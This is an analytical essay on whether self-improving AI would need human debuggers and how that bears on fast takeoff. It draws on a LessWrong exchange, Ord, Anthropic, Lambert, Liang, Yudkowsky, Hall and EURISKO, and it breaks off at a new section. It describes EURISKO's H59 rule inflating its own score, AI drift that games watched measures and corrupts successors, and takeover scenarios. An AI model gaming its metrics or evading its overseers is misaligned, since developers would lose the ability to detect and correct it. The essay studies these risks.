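# Would a self-improving AI need people to debug it, and what would that mean for a fast takeoff?

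## What the dispute is about

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps to produce the next. Some researchers think this could lead to a fast takeoff (or hard takeoff), in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. One objection from engineering is that complex systems fail, and someone then has to find and fix the fault. If that has to be a person, AI can improve itself only as fast as people can repair it. The usual reply is that human-level AI systems could repair themselves or one another.

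### An exchange on LessWrong

The disagreement appears clearly in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. In *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk*, one commenter complained that people who worry about AI underrate "the difficulty of making anything work in production at all". The commenter claimed to be an AI researcher and to manage a software team for safety-critical systems. The argument does not depend on these credentials, which nobody could check. The comments came from an account called username2, and another participant pointed out that anyone could have written them.

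A respondent thought the complaint was about dates, and asked how likely it was that AI smarter than the human race would arrive by 2050, by 2100 and so on. The engineer replied that the doubt was about whether a runaway process would happen at all, not when, since the AI might get "stuck in a silly loop" or crash in a complex environment. The engineer wrote that a hard takeoff is harder to imagine if every time the AI "goes off the rails it requires intervention of a human debugger".

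The respondent replied that once an AI reaches human level and can run as several copies at once, another copy can do the debugging. The respondent thought this followed from the definition of human-level AI.

The engineer replied that a man with paranoid schizophrenia does not solve his problems by psychoanalysing a copy of himself. The respondent had assumed that a working AI would do the debugging, when "the setup is that the AGI itself is flawed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the thread's term for human-level AI.) The engineer added that engineering projects hardly ever work on the first try, and that living things recover only from the kinds of errors evolution prepared them for. The engineer thought a hard takeoff on the first try was about as likely as the Large Hadron Collider making black holes.

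The respondent rejected the comparison, arguing that a person with paranoid schizophrenia might well be able to lead someone else through cognitive behavioural therapy. The respondent also argued that the case for worrying about AI does not require a takeoff on the first try, and that an AI's initial failure to do some harmful thing does not prove it will still refrain after modifying itself many times. The exchange ended with a complaint that the two were talking past each other.

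The engineer and the respondent were talking about different problems. The engineer had in mind an AI that stops working, while the respondent's last point concerned an AI that keeps working but comes to behave differently. They also both relied on the phrase "human level" without defining it. If it means AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable human professional, including AI research, then the respondent is right that it includes debugging, because people who do AI research spend much of their time finding and fixing what breaks. But the definition does not settle whether an instance can detect a fault that it shares with the system it is examining. Two copies of one model have the same learned parameters and may well go wrong on the same cases, whereas two human colleagues have different blind spots. The therapy example suggests a way around this, since someone with poor judgment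 about their own condition may still be able to follow a procedure that works.

The thread comes from a time when AI could not do serious software work. One participant imagined a program that reasons about code and finds security holes in important systems, but knew of nothing close to it. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by 2026 one of the company's Claude models had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks. The engineer had asked the other side for working code, and there is now a good deal of it to examine.

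### Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines could improve machines without limit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that this passage only implies the repetition, in which each machine designs a better one in turn. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord writes it out as a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third.

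Good's argument starts with a machine that already fits his definition of ultraintelligent. Debugging is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would debug better than any person, and the engineer's objection does not apply to it. The objection applies to the earlier period, when AI systems are about as able as the people who build them and still have faults. Good did see a different difficulty. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

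AI companies now pursue a form of self-improvement in which AI systems do the research, write the code and run the experiments that go into the next model. The word "self" suggests another form, a program that rewrites its own code, and Ord's usage covers it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself. Besides better code and designs, it lists two other mechanisms, one that works through data and one that works through groups of AI systems that divide up the labour and specialise.

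Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Ord sets no minimum. People may still do almost all of the work, or none, and the gains may explode or fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Scientific American's report on the essay, uses the looser wording of successors built "with little human input".

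The difference in wording matters for the dispute about debugging. Under Anthropic's wording, a process that still depends on human repairs is not recursive self-improvement, so the definition alone settles whether the engineer is right. Under Ord's wording, the process is already under way with people in it, and one can ask how fast it could go while they remain. Ord's broader definition is the better one to use because it leaves the dispute open.

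In that sense, a good deal of self-improvement is already happening. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. The share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only at a high level; by August the figure was 26%. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that companies such as Recursive now openly aim to build self-improving AI. But researchers still disagree about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

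Definitions of a fast takeoff also vary, partly because people measure different things. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold gradually, over decades or longer, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later argued for the gradualist side and proposed a test based on world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By this test, a takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year without first doubling over four. Christiano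 gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to describe AI progress itself, when years of advances happen in months or less. The survey of researchers defines it as each AI developing the next faster and better than before, which produces exponential growth. Exponential growth alone is a weak test, because some measures of AI progress are already exponential. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, yet Chan and colleagues describe the progress of recent years as rapid but largely steady. Ord shows how much the exact form of growth matters. In the standard model, capability grows at a rate proportional to capability raised to a power *r*. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes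 less time than the last, and capability goes to infinity at a finite date.

These tests can give different results for the same events. Yudkowsky expects that regulators might keep useful AI products off the market for years, so output would hardly change while capability rose sharply. For a question about debugging, the most useful measure is the calendar time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, because the time people spend on repairs is also calendar time. By this measure, a takeoff is fast if it takes days to months rather than years or decades.

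Takeoff speed matters because it affects whether people can do safety work by trial and error, much of which is debugging. In a slow takeoff, people can test AI systems somewhat below human level, see how the systems respond and correct the problems they find. The worry described in the Astral Codex Ten post is that in a fast takeoff, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, with no experimental trial and error.

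### Debugging, breakdown and drift

Debugging has four steps: noticing that a system has gone wrong, finding the cause, repairing it and checking the repair. An AI may be able to do some of these steps but not others. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, compared with the two to three days a person would normally have needed.

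That is impressive debugging, and it covers the last three steps. Crashes on that scale are hard to miss, and a person decided that the incident needed attention and handed it over. Diagnosis also doesn't always go so well. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anyone who claims that AI "can debug itself" needs to specify which steps they mean, and for what kind of fault.

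The LessWrong commenters did not distinguish between two kinds of failure. In a breakdown, the system stops making progress: it loops, crashes or builds on a mistake. The engineer's example was a delivery truck that keeps making right turns until it runs out of fuel. In drift, the system keeps working well, but toward something its makers did not intend. Another participant gave the example of a Soviet manager who meets a quota by producing worthless goods.

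The engineer's inference from human debugging to a slow takeoff holds if the AI crashes. Like the truck without fuel, a crashed AI makes no progress until somebody comes to help. The inference fails if the AI drifts, because a drifting AI is like the factory: it keeps running, the figures look fine, and nobody sends for help. People would have every reason to want the fault repaired, and may have good reason to want a slow takeoff, but the process does not have to wait for them. Drift is therefore a poor reason to *expect* a slow takeoff.

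The two also differ in which step is hard. A crash is obvious, and the hard part is finding its cause. With drift, the main difficulty is noticing it, because the system may have learned to satisfy the measures that people watch. Some breakdowns are also hard to notice. An AI that builds on an early mistake may seem to make progress for a long time before the work turns out to be useless.

The engineer was relaxed about both, arguing that all software is buggy and that testing, insurance, liability law and regulation already deal with buggy software where lives depend on it. The engineer thought an AI that turned against people would be different in kind, and that nobody had shown one. The participant with the Soviet example thought the difference was only one of scale, and that the same dynamic in an AI managing the global health system could do irreparable damage. A truck stuck in a loop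 does limited harm before the tow truck arrives, but only if somebody outside the system can still see the fault and stop it.

### Where the two sides part

The dispute is mostly about facts. One question is whether an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out many steps of a task by itself with tools such as a code editor, can recover from its own mistakes. If it usually can, most breakdowns take some computing time but no human attention, and the engineer is wrong to picture a person called in at every failure. If it often cannot, the respondent's argument requires copies of the same model to catch what the first one missed. The psychiatric comparison was a guess on this point. Whether the copies succeed depends on how often they make the same errors and whether they can check the work against something outside their own judgment, such as a test that the repaired program either passes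 or fails.

The dispute is also about whether AI systems doing AI research still need people, and for which parts of the work. Chan and colleagues count tasks that resist automation among the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion, and say that data are lacking on which tasks those will be. Debugging could be one of them. They also point out, as neither commenter did, that people may lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they do less of the research. A process could then need human debuggers when few people were still able to do the job.

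Even if the process keeps running, the AI's original aims may not survive, because each generation would help to shape the next. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Anthropic considers a less dramatic possibility, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds as models build their successors. Both would be forms of drift, and repairing crashes would not prevent either.

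Needing people to debug the AI would not by itself rule out a fast takeoff. The remaining question is how much delay they would cause, which depends on how often they must step in and how long they take. Yudkowsky once imagined minds that run a million times as fast as a human mind and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If a person took an eight-hour day to make a repair, such a mind would lose about 900 years of thinking time. Present systems are nothing like that, but a repair that hardly matters early in a takeoff could be the main obstacle later, when the AI runs much faster. Ord makes the general point using "generation time", the time one full round of self-improvement takes. Growth can approach a vertical line only if that time shrinks rapidly toward zero, which cannot happen while every round has to wait for a person.

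## The case that people would have to keep debugging the system

The engineer in the LessWrong exchange made the argument in pieces, in reply to other people's comments. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Engineered systems rarely work the first time, and a system that redesigns itself is a newly engineered system after every round.
2. In a complex environment, many failures are of kinds nobody planned for, so no ready-made repair exists.
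3. A system that fails in such a way often lacks the very ability it would need to diagnose the failure.
4. Copies of the system lack that ability too.
5. So someone outside the system has to step in.
6. Self-improvement then moves at that person's pace, which is too slow for a fast takeoff.

The argument depends most on the premise that copies of an AI would miss the same faults as the original. Suppose an AI breaks down in a way nobody foresaw and cannot work out why. If a second instance can find the fault, the AI can repair itself with some extra computing time and without an engineer. But if every copy misses the same fault, running more of them won't help.

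The premises also don't establish that a *person* must step in, since a different AI model or an automatic test would be outside the system too. The argument assumes that neither is good enough for the faults that matter. It also depends on how often such faults turn up. People would set the pace of the whole process if every round of self-improvement produced one, but would cause only an occasional pause if one round in a thousand did.

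### First attempts and cheap attempts

Most people who have built something complicated would agree that first attempts usually fail. The main objection is that failures hardly matter if each attempt takes little effort. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a program called EURISKO to search for new microcircuit devices. In *EURISKO* (1983), he put the yield at about one interesting device for every 500 plausible candidates. A person would soon give up at those odds, but a computer that tries 1,500 independent candidates has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

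The objection is right about many parts of AI research. An agent can try a thousand small changes to a piece of code overnight and keep the one that runs fastest, and the failures use only computing time. But this works only if a failed attempt leaves the agent intact and there is a reliable way to tell success from failure. An AI that modifies itself can protect itself by changing a copy and keeping the old version. It can go back to that version after a bad change, but doing so doesn't fix what went wrong. If every change the AI can think of fails for a reason it cannot find, it is unharmed but cannot improve. Telling success from failure is harder, because the flawed AI may be the one judging the results. And some faults show up only after a full training run, which is far too expensive to repeat 1,500 times.

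Some critics make a similar point about plans for seizing power. In scenarios of AI takeover, people often fail in their first attempt to give a superintelligent AI the right aims, while the AI succeeds in its first attempt to manufacture some new weapon. People who have worked in manufacturing know how much work it takes to turn a design into a working product, and these critics expect the world to see a botched attempt long before a successful one. One reply is that the AI could practise in simulation, as game-playing programs do, and make most of its mistakes there without consequences. Another is that a plan could be catastrophic for people even if it fails to achieve the AI's aims. For example, an AI might kill everyone with a virus and then run out of spare parts.

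The reply about simulation is weaker than it looks, because a simulator contains only what its builders knew. Lenat observed that a discovery program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator might find Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. This is less of a problem for self-redesign than for a takeover, because most of the work of self-redesign happens inside computers, where the AI can test its changes directly instead of simulating them.

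### Failures nobody planned for

The engineer's remark that living things recover only from familiar kinds of damage resembles a theory in biology called highly optimized tolerance, which says that highly evolved networks can resist some disturbances but are very sensitive to others. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, tested the theory on three mathematical models of the cycle in which cells grow and divide. They varied the models at random to see which parts were sensitive, and found fragile mechanisms that drugs in cancer trials already target. *Systems biology of the modified branched Entner-Doudoroff pathway in Sulfolobus solfataricus* gives infection as an example of a disturbance that complex organisms do not anticipate. It also notes that redundancy helps, as in yeast, where cells with two branches in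 one signalling pathway respond faster and more robustly than cells engineered to have only one.

The biology supports the idea that built-in recovery is specialised. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can reason, because such an AI would not be limited to the repairs that worked for its ancestors. Humans, for example, invented antibiotics to treat infections that their natural defences handle poorly.

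Something similar applies to the evidence from accidents. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a list of general observations about such systems, calls human practitioners their "adaptable element" because they adjust the system, often from moment to moment, to keep production up and accidents down. But this describes systems in which only people could adapt, and human-level AI would by definition have much of the same ability.

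Even if automation does nearly everything, people may have to stay for the rare cases it can't handle. A self-driving car that needs its driver on one trip in a hundred must carry a driver on all hundred, because nobody knows beforehand which trip it will be. Most of the value of automation comes from removing the person, so most of it arrives only when the last 1% of cases is automated.

Even if each kind of problem is rare, most cases may have at least one. Engineers at one mortgage startup found that they could automate about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan. But most loans had some uncommon complication, such as income from alimony or a former spouse on the title, that required a person. If each loan has 20 features, each with an independent 5% chance of needing special treatment, about 64% of loans will need a person.

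Far more than 20 things can go wrong in a round of AI development. But a stalled experiment can wait until morning while others continue, whereas a car may need help within a second. One engineer can therefore look after many experiments, and how many depends on how long it takes to understand each problem.

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with close to 15 years' experience, argues that much of what engineers know about a program is not in the code, such as why the team chose an odd design or which module has broken every time somebody changed it. Today's coding agents have to guess when they lack this background. The programmer doubts that AI companies can simply train agents not to guess, because an agent that asked about everything would get nothing done. Developers end up running perhaps five tasks in parallel and trying to correct agents that have reached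 wrong conclusions.

The same programmer grants that larger memories, or agents that learn as they work, could remove much of the problem, and that agents may eventually rewrite bad code faster than it accumulates. Agents' lack of background is a good reason to expect people to be involved now, but a weaker reason to expect it after AI reaches human level, since a capable new employee also starts without the background and picks it up.

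### EURISKO

Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976, after his earlier program AM had stalled. AM explored elementary mathematics by altering and combining concepts, guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), reports that the share of AM's ideas that were any good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics worked for sets but not for numbers. Lenat wrote some new ones, which helped slightly. EURISKO was supposed to write new heuristics itself. It stored them in the same format as other concepts, so that heuristics could modify heuristics.

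The program's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then fought about 10,000 simulated battles, adjusting its designs as it went. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

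After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through EURISKO's output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. He wrote that he sometimes caught errors that EURISKO would have corrected itself, but only after wasting enormous amounts of time. For those errors, a human debugger made the program much faster but was not strictly necessary.

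Lenat's program EURISKO needed a person to debug a heuristic called H59. Soon after EURISKO created this rule, its score for usefulness rose almost to the maximum. Lenat was excited, but could not see what the rule had done to earn the score. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The fault was also hard to fix, because EURISKO's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. In the end he set aside a small section of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

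H59 is the best support in EURISKO's history for the premise that a flawed system cannot diagnose itself. The program scored the rule very highly, and a second copy of EURISKO with the same scoring system would have scored it just as highly. But the fault was closer to drift than to breakdown, since the program kept running and would have continued even if Lenat had never looked. His repair also protected the scoring from other rules of this type, so nobody had to catch them one by one.

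EURISKO handled some other faults without help. It once loosened a heuristic by replacing an "and" with an "or", found that the new version was useless, deleted it and created rules against repeating the mistake. It also recorded how long its functions usually took, so it could detect when it might be in an endless loop. Another time, it created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic happened to be one of the first it deleted, which Lenat put down to luck. But when the program modified the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced bugs. Lenat thought that a large program is in a kind of unstable equilibrium, so that almost any random change produces an error.

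EURISKO, a single program from the early 1980s, is enough to show that a self-modifying system can produce a fault that scores as a success on its own measures, but not to show how common such faults would be in a modern AI. It changed code by applying simple operations, and Lenat blamed the bugs in its control code partly on its poor grasp of programming. An AI that could do the work of a capable programmer would not have that weakness.

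There is also some doubt about how much of the work EURISKO did. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that Lenat was the real winner of the tournament and used EURISKO for calculations that would have been tedious by hand. If so, EURISKO depended on a person even more than Lenat admitted, but it is also a weaker example of self-improvement. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why AM succeeded and failed, and added that AM was not the only such case.

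### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more recent argument against fast takeoff, which relies less on bugs and more on friction. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing new models and expects very rapid progress for a year or more. But he argues that recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the models can keep improving themselves, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and the process does not lose efficiency as it goes. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

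Part of the friction is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a lower error does not guarantee that people will find it more useful. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, most of the work goes into the last few per cent of performance, as it does with self-driving cars. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% is over 90% of the challenge, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

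Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Similar models also draw on the same range of solutions, so additional agents will often repeat what others have proposed. This applies the earlier premise about copies to new ideas instead of repairs. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, although Lambert does not expect this to slow progress much.

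The claim about 300 tasks, which describes a limit on human managers, is the weakest of these. Lambert says AI models will soon run into the same limit but gives no evidence, and an AI that was good at dividing up a project could also take over managing it. Automation has also moved quickly since the essay appeared, as Anthropic's figures for its own research show. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that work with coding agents also took off at OpenAI in 2026. These facts count against the idea that automation will stay confined to narrow tasks. They do not show that each round of improvement brings a bigger gain than the last, which an explosion would require.

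Lambert's conclusion doesn't depend on the engineer's. If Lambert is right, takeoff will be slow even if no person ever has to debug anything, because an AI that never crashed could still run short of good ideas or computing power. An AI could also crash often and still improve quickly if the repairs were quick.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives the limit on parallel agents a mathematical form. The starting point is Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs on more processors. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel on *N* processors, the speed-up is

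1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, even an unlimited number of processors makes the program only 10 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. In Liang's model, agents take the place of processors, and the work they cannot share is the novel part of a task, where an agent cannot reliably predict what the person in charge would want.

Liang treats a task as *E* separate decisions, of which a fraction *ν* are novel. People have to specify what they want in the novel cases. They also have to verify the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces, at a cost per decision of *v*, *c* and *d*. Total human effort is then

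*H* = (*ν* + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*

Better agents reduce the four terms in brackets, but unless all of them fall to zero, a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions, which make each kind of effort proportional to the size of the task.

The part of Liang's argument about correcting errors is the closest to debugging. If each step of a job independently has a 99% chance of success, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. Liang supposes that a person checks the work often enough to keep each stretch between checks at least 80% likely to succeed. This means checking every 4 steps if the agent is 95% reliable per step, and every 22 steps if it is 99% reliable. Liang infers that the number of checks stays proportional to the length of the job.

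That is true at any fixed level of reliability, but a self-improving system would become more reliable. By the same formula, an agent that is 99.9% reliable needs a check only every 223 steps. Liang assumes, following the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that each extra nine of reliability takes about the same amount of engineering. If so, each extra nine cuts the human work on a given job to a tenth, and people would stay just as busy only if jobs became ten times as long each time.

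Liang then applies the model to recursive self-improvement. Many instances can share routine work such as tuning an AI model's settings, but new architectures and training methods are almost entirely novel. Liang argues that these insights come one at a time, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before, so adding more instances does not help.

It is plausible that discoveries have to come one after another because each builds on the last, but this is a further assumption that doesn't follow from the equations. The equations treat decisions as roughly independent, and many workers can divide independent decisions among themselves. Even if discoveries do have to come in sequence, a thousand instances can try a thousand different ideas for the next breakthrough at the same time, which could shorten the wait for each one. This only helps if the ideas differ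 and something can identify the good one.

Liang also describes how the bottleneck could ease. Where a proof or a test can show that work is correct, people hardly need to verify it. An agent that learned during a task would also face fewer novel decisions over time. If the share of decisions that were novel was inversely proportional to the time spent, the effort of specifying the work would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but says no current system learns like this.

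The model also doesn't specify who has to do the serial thinking. When Liang applies it to self-improvement, *H* can stand for the AI's own effort as well as that of the people overseeing it. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a human researcher could do a year of serial thinking in under four days. So Liang denies that running many instances would produce a fast takeoff, but allows that faster thinking might. The model supports the engineer's argument only if no instance of the AI can supply the missing insight or repair.

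## The case that AI systems could debug one another

The respondent on LessWrong took only two sentences to explain why human-level AI would not need a human debugger. At full length, the argument has these steps:

1. People debug AI systems with general intelligence, helped by tools such as logs, tests and code editors.
2. Human-level AI has that intelligence and can use the same tools.
3. It can therefore debug AI systems as complex as itself, including other instances of the same model.
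4. Unlike a human expert, it is easy to copy, and the copies can work faster than people and take on different roles.
5. So the supply of debuggers depends on computing power, and self-improvement does not have to wait for people.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Engineers who rescue a failed training run use no special faculty; they read, guess, test and try again. The fourth premise matters because skilled debuggers are scarce. Each one takes decades to educate and can work on only one problem at a time. If 500 experiments fail overnight, a laboratory with enough computing power could assign a separate instance of the AI to each. The third premise is the doubtful one, because general intelligence may not include the ability to find one's own faults.

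### What "human level" includes

The respondent relied on the definition of human-level AI. But "human level" describes an average over many tasks, and an AI could reach it by being very good at finding some kinds of fault and very bad at finding others.

The faults left in a system are also a biased sample. Suppose an AI finds 90% of the bugs in programs that people have written, as a capable engineer might. It then writes a program with 100 bugs, checks its work and misses 10. Its success rate on people's programs doesn't show how many of those 10 a second check would find, because that depends on why the AI missed them. It will find about nine if it missed them by chance, but may find none if it missed them because it misunderstands something.

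Human experts have this problem too, so they ask a colleague to look. The argument works only if one AI instance is as useful to another as a colleague would be.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's essay

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) took more care over the definition. Their one absolute condition for an intelligence explosion is that the AI must understand its own design. They first argue, much as the respondent did, that an AGI would meet this condition by definition, because it has all the forms of intelligence that people have and at least some people would understand how an AGI works. But they add that an AI with only enough general intelligence to be a household servant might not be able to work in an AI laboratory. They therefore count only an AI that can compete with the best human minds, and say the explosion starts when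 such an AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

This closes the gap in the definition, but the essay now assumes the ability to debug AI, so it cannot show that a human-level AI would have that ability. The explosion it describes also doesn't have to be fast. A century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence would still count as an explosion of sorts.

The futurist Peter Bishop questioned the condition in a reply printed with the 2012 book version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay. He wrote that people might build an AGI, particularly a neural network, without understanding how it works, and that the AGI then need not understand itself either. He was right about the direction AI would take, since developers now train models instead of designing them part by part, and cannot fully explain what the trained networks do. But most debugging doesn't require a full explanation.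 An engineer can trace a crash to a corrupted file without understanding how the network works, and so could an AI.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues for a stricter version of the condition, that a system can modify itself completely only if it can recover an adequate description of its own workings. It claims that current language models show no more than "quasi-introspection". This seriously limits a model that tries to examine itself from the inside. It is a smaller problem for one instance debugging another, which can open the other's code, parameters and logs as files, as a human engineer would. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, but that result limits human debuggers as well.

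Loosemore and Goertzel also consider whether the AI's software might be too complex even for an AI that understands it. They first suggest that the AI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware, since a thousandfold increase in speed would be enough for an intelligence explosion. This is a poor answer to the engineer, because faster hardware wouldn't free an AI that is stuck in a loop, and developing it is another engineering project that may fail on the first try. Their better answer is that an AI could connect directly to programming tools, including formal verification systems, which prove that a program meets its specification. It could then check far more of its work than a human programmer has the patience for.

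Loosemore and Goertzel's most important point for debugging is that an AI's expertise could be copied, while every human expert has to learn from the beginning. If one AI became a world expert in some field, they write, people could clone it to produce "an instant community of collaborating experts". Copying would help with the undocumented knowledge that coding agents now lack, since one instance could spend months acquiring it and every copy would start with it. The number of copies depends on the hardware. If each needed a world-class supercomputer, they thought a massive effort might produce hundreds within a couple of years, but probably not a million.

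Copying the expert also copies any false beliefs it has about the system, a disadvantage the essay does not discuss.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about copying in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for experiments. He also gives an example of the limits of many minds working in parallel. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which lets little information pass between brains. AI instances could in principle exchange information much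 faster, but today's agents mostly send one another written messages, so some of the same difficulty remains.

### Von Neumann with his own source code

Yudkowsky also imagines a version of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician famous for the speed and range of his thinking, who can run some chains of thought very fast, read his own source code and try out branches of himself. He thinks this von Neumann could very likely improve himself all the way to superintelligence.

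The branches matter most for debugging, because von Neumann could copy himself, change one thing in the copy, give it some problems and compare its results with his own. If the copy went mad, he could delete it and study what he had changed. The original would stay sane throughout, whereas the engineer pictures a patient who has only another patient to help him. This works only if von Neumann can recognise a better mind when he has made one. That is easy if the test is a set of mathematical problems with known answers, and much harder if the change affects the copy's taste in problems or what it wants. Yudkowsky accepts that von Neumann might be more cautious if he worried about damaging his own goals.

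Yudkowsky's confident prediction applies only to minds well above von Neumann's level, and he is less sure the further below that level one goes. He writes that people noticeably less clever than von Neumann might manage it too, and that an AI made of separate, easily tested parts might start the process while still duller than a human in some ways. He adds that his uncertainty is not evidence that AI must go far beyond humans first.

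This leaves a gap that matters to the dispute about debugging, because the engineer's objection concerns AI about as able as its makers. A typical AI researcher is less able than von Neumann, so an AI could be human-level and still fall in the range where Yudkowsky makes no strong claim.

### Hall on why earlier programs ran out of steam

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall proposes a theory of what changes at higher levels. By then, researchers had tried for half a century to build programs that improve themselves, and every one had stalled. Some people in the field called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall found that the programs either learned from experience but only within a fixed area, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Lenat's AM and EURISKO came closest to what researchers wanted, but they also stalled.

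Part of the explanation is that as a program builds more complicated structures, it has more ways to combine them, and good combinations become harder to find. Another part is bias, because any system that learns quickly has to favour some kinds of idea over others. The more strongly it does so, the more likely it is to get stuck with ideas that look better than similar ones but are far from the best. Hall pointed out that evolution faces the same growing search problem. By this reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, and since it went on, there must be some way to keep the search manageable.

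Hall asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a system can keep improving without limit. Von Neumann had similarly suggested that machines below a critical size can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves. Hall thought the best evidence for universality was the scientific community. A single scientist can become set in his ways and resist a new theory for the rest of his life, but the community still moves on because people have different biases and somebody eventually has one that fits the facts. Hall argued that if people can build a human-level AI, they can also build a system that works like the scientific community.

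He thought a takeoff would be slower than many people imagined. Average human ability, he suggested, might fall just short of universality, so a takeoff would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also expected the early versions to be "incomplete and full of bugs".

Some of Hall's reasons look weaker now. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but AI now writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic. And if AI is easy to copy, the first research-level AI could become a community as soon as there were enough computers to run the copies. But the scientific community Hall describes works because its members have different biases, and ten thousand copies of one scientist might all have the same ones.

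### How a copy can differ from the instance it checks

Copies of a model share their parameters, but they don't have to share anything else. There are at least four useful differences.

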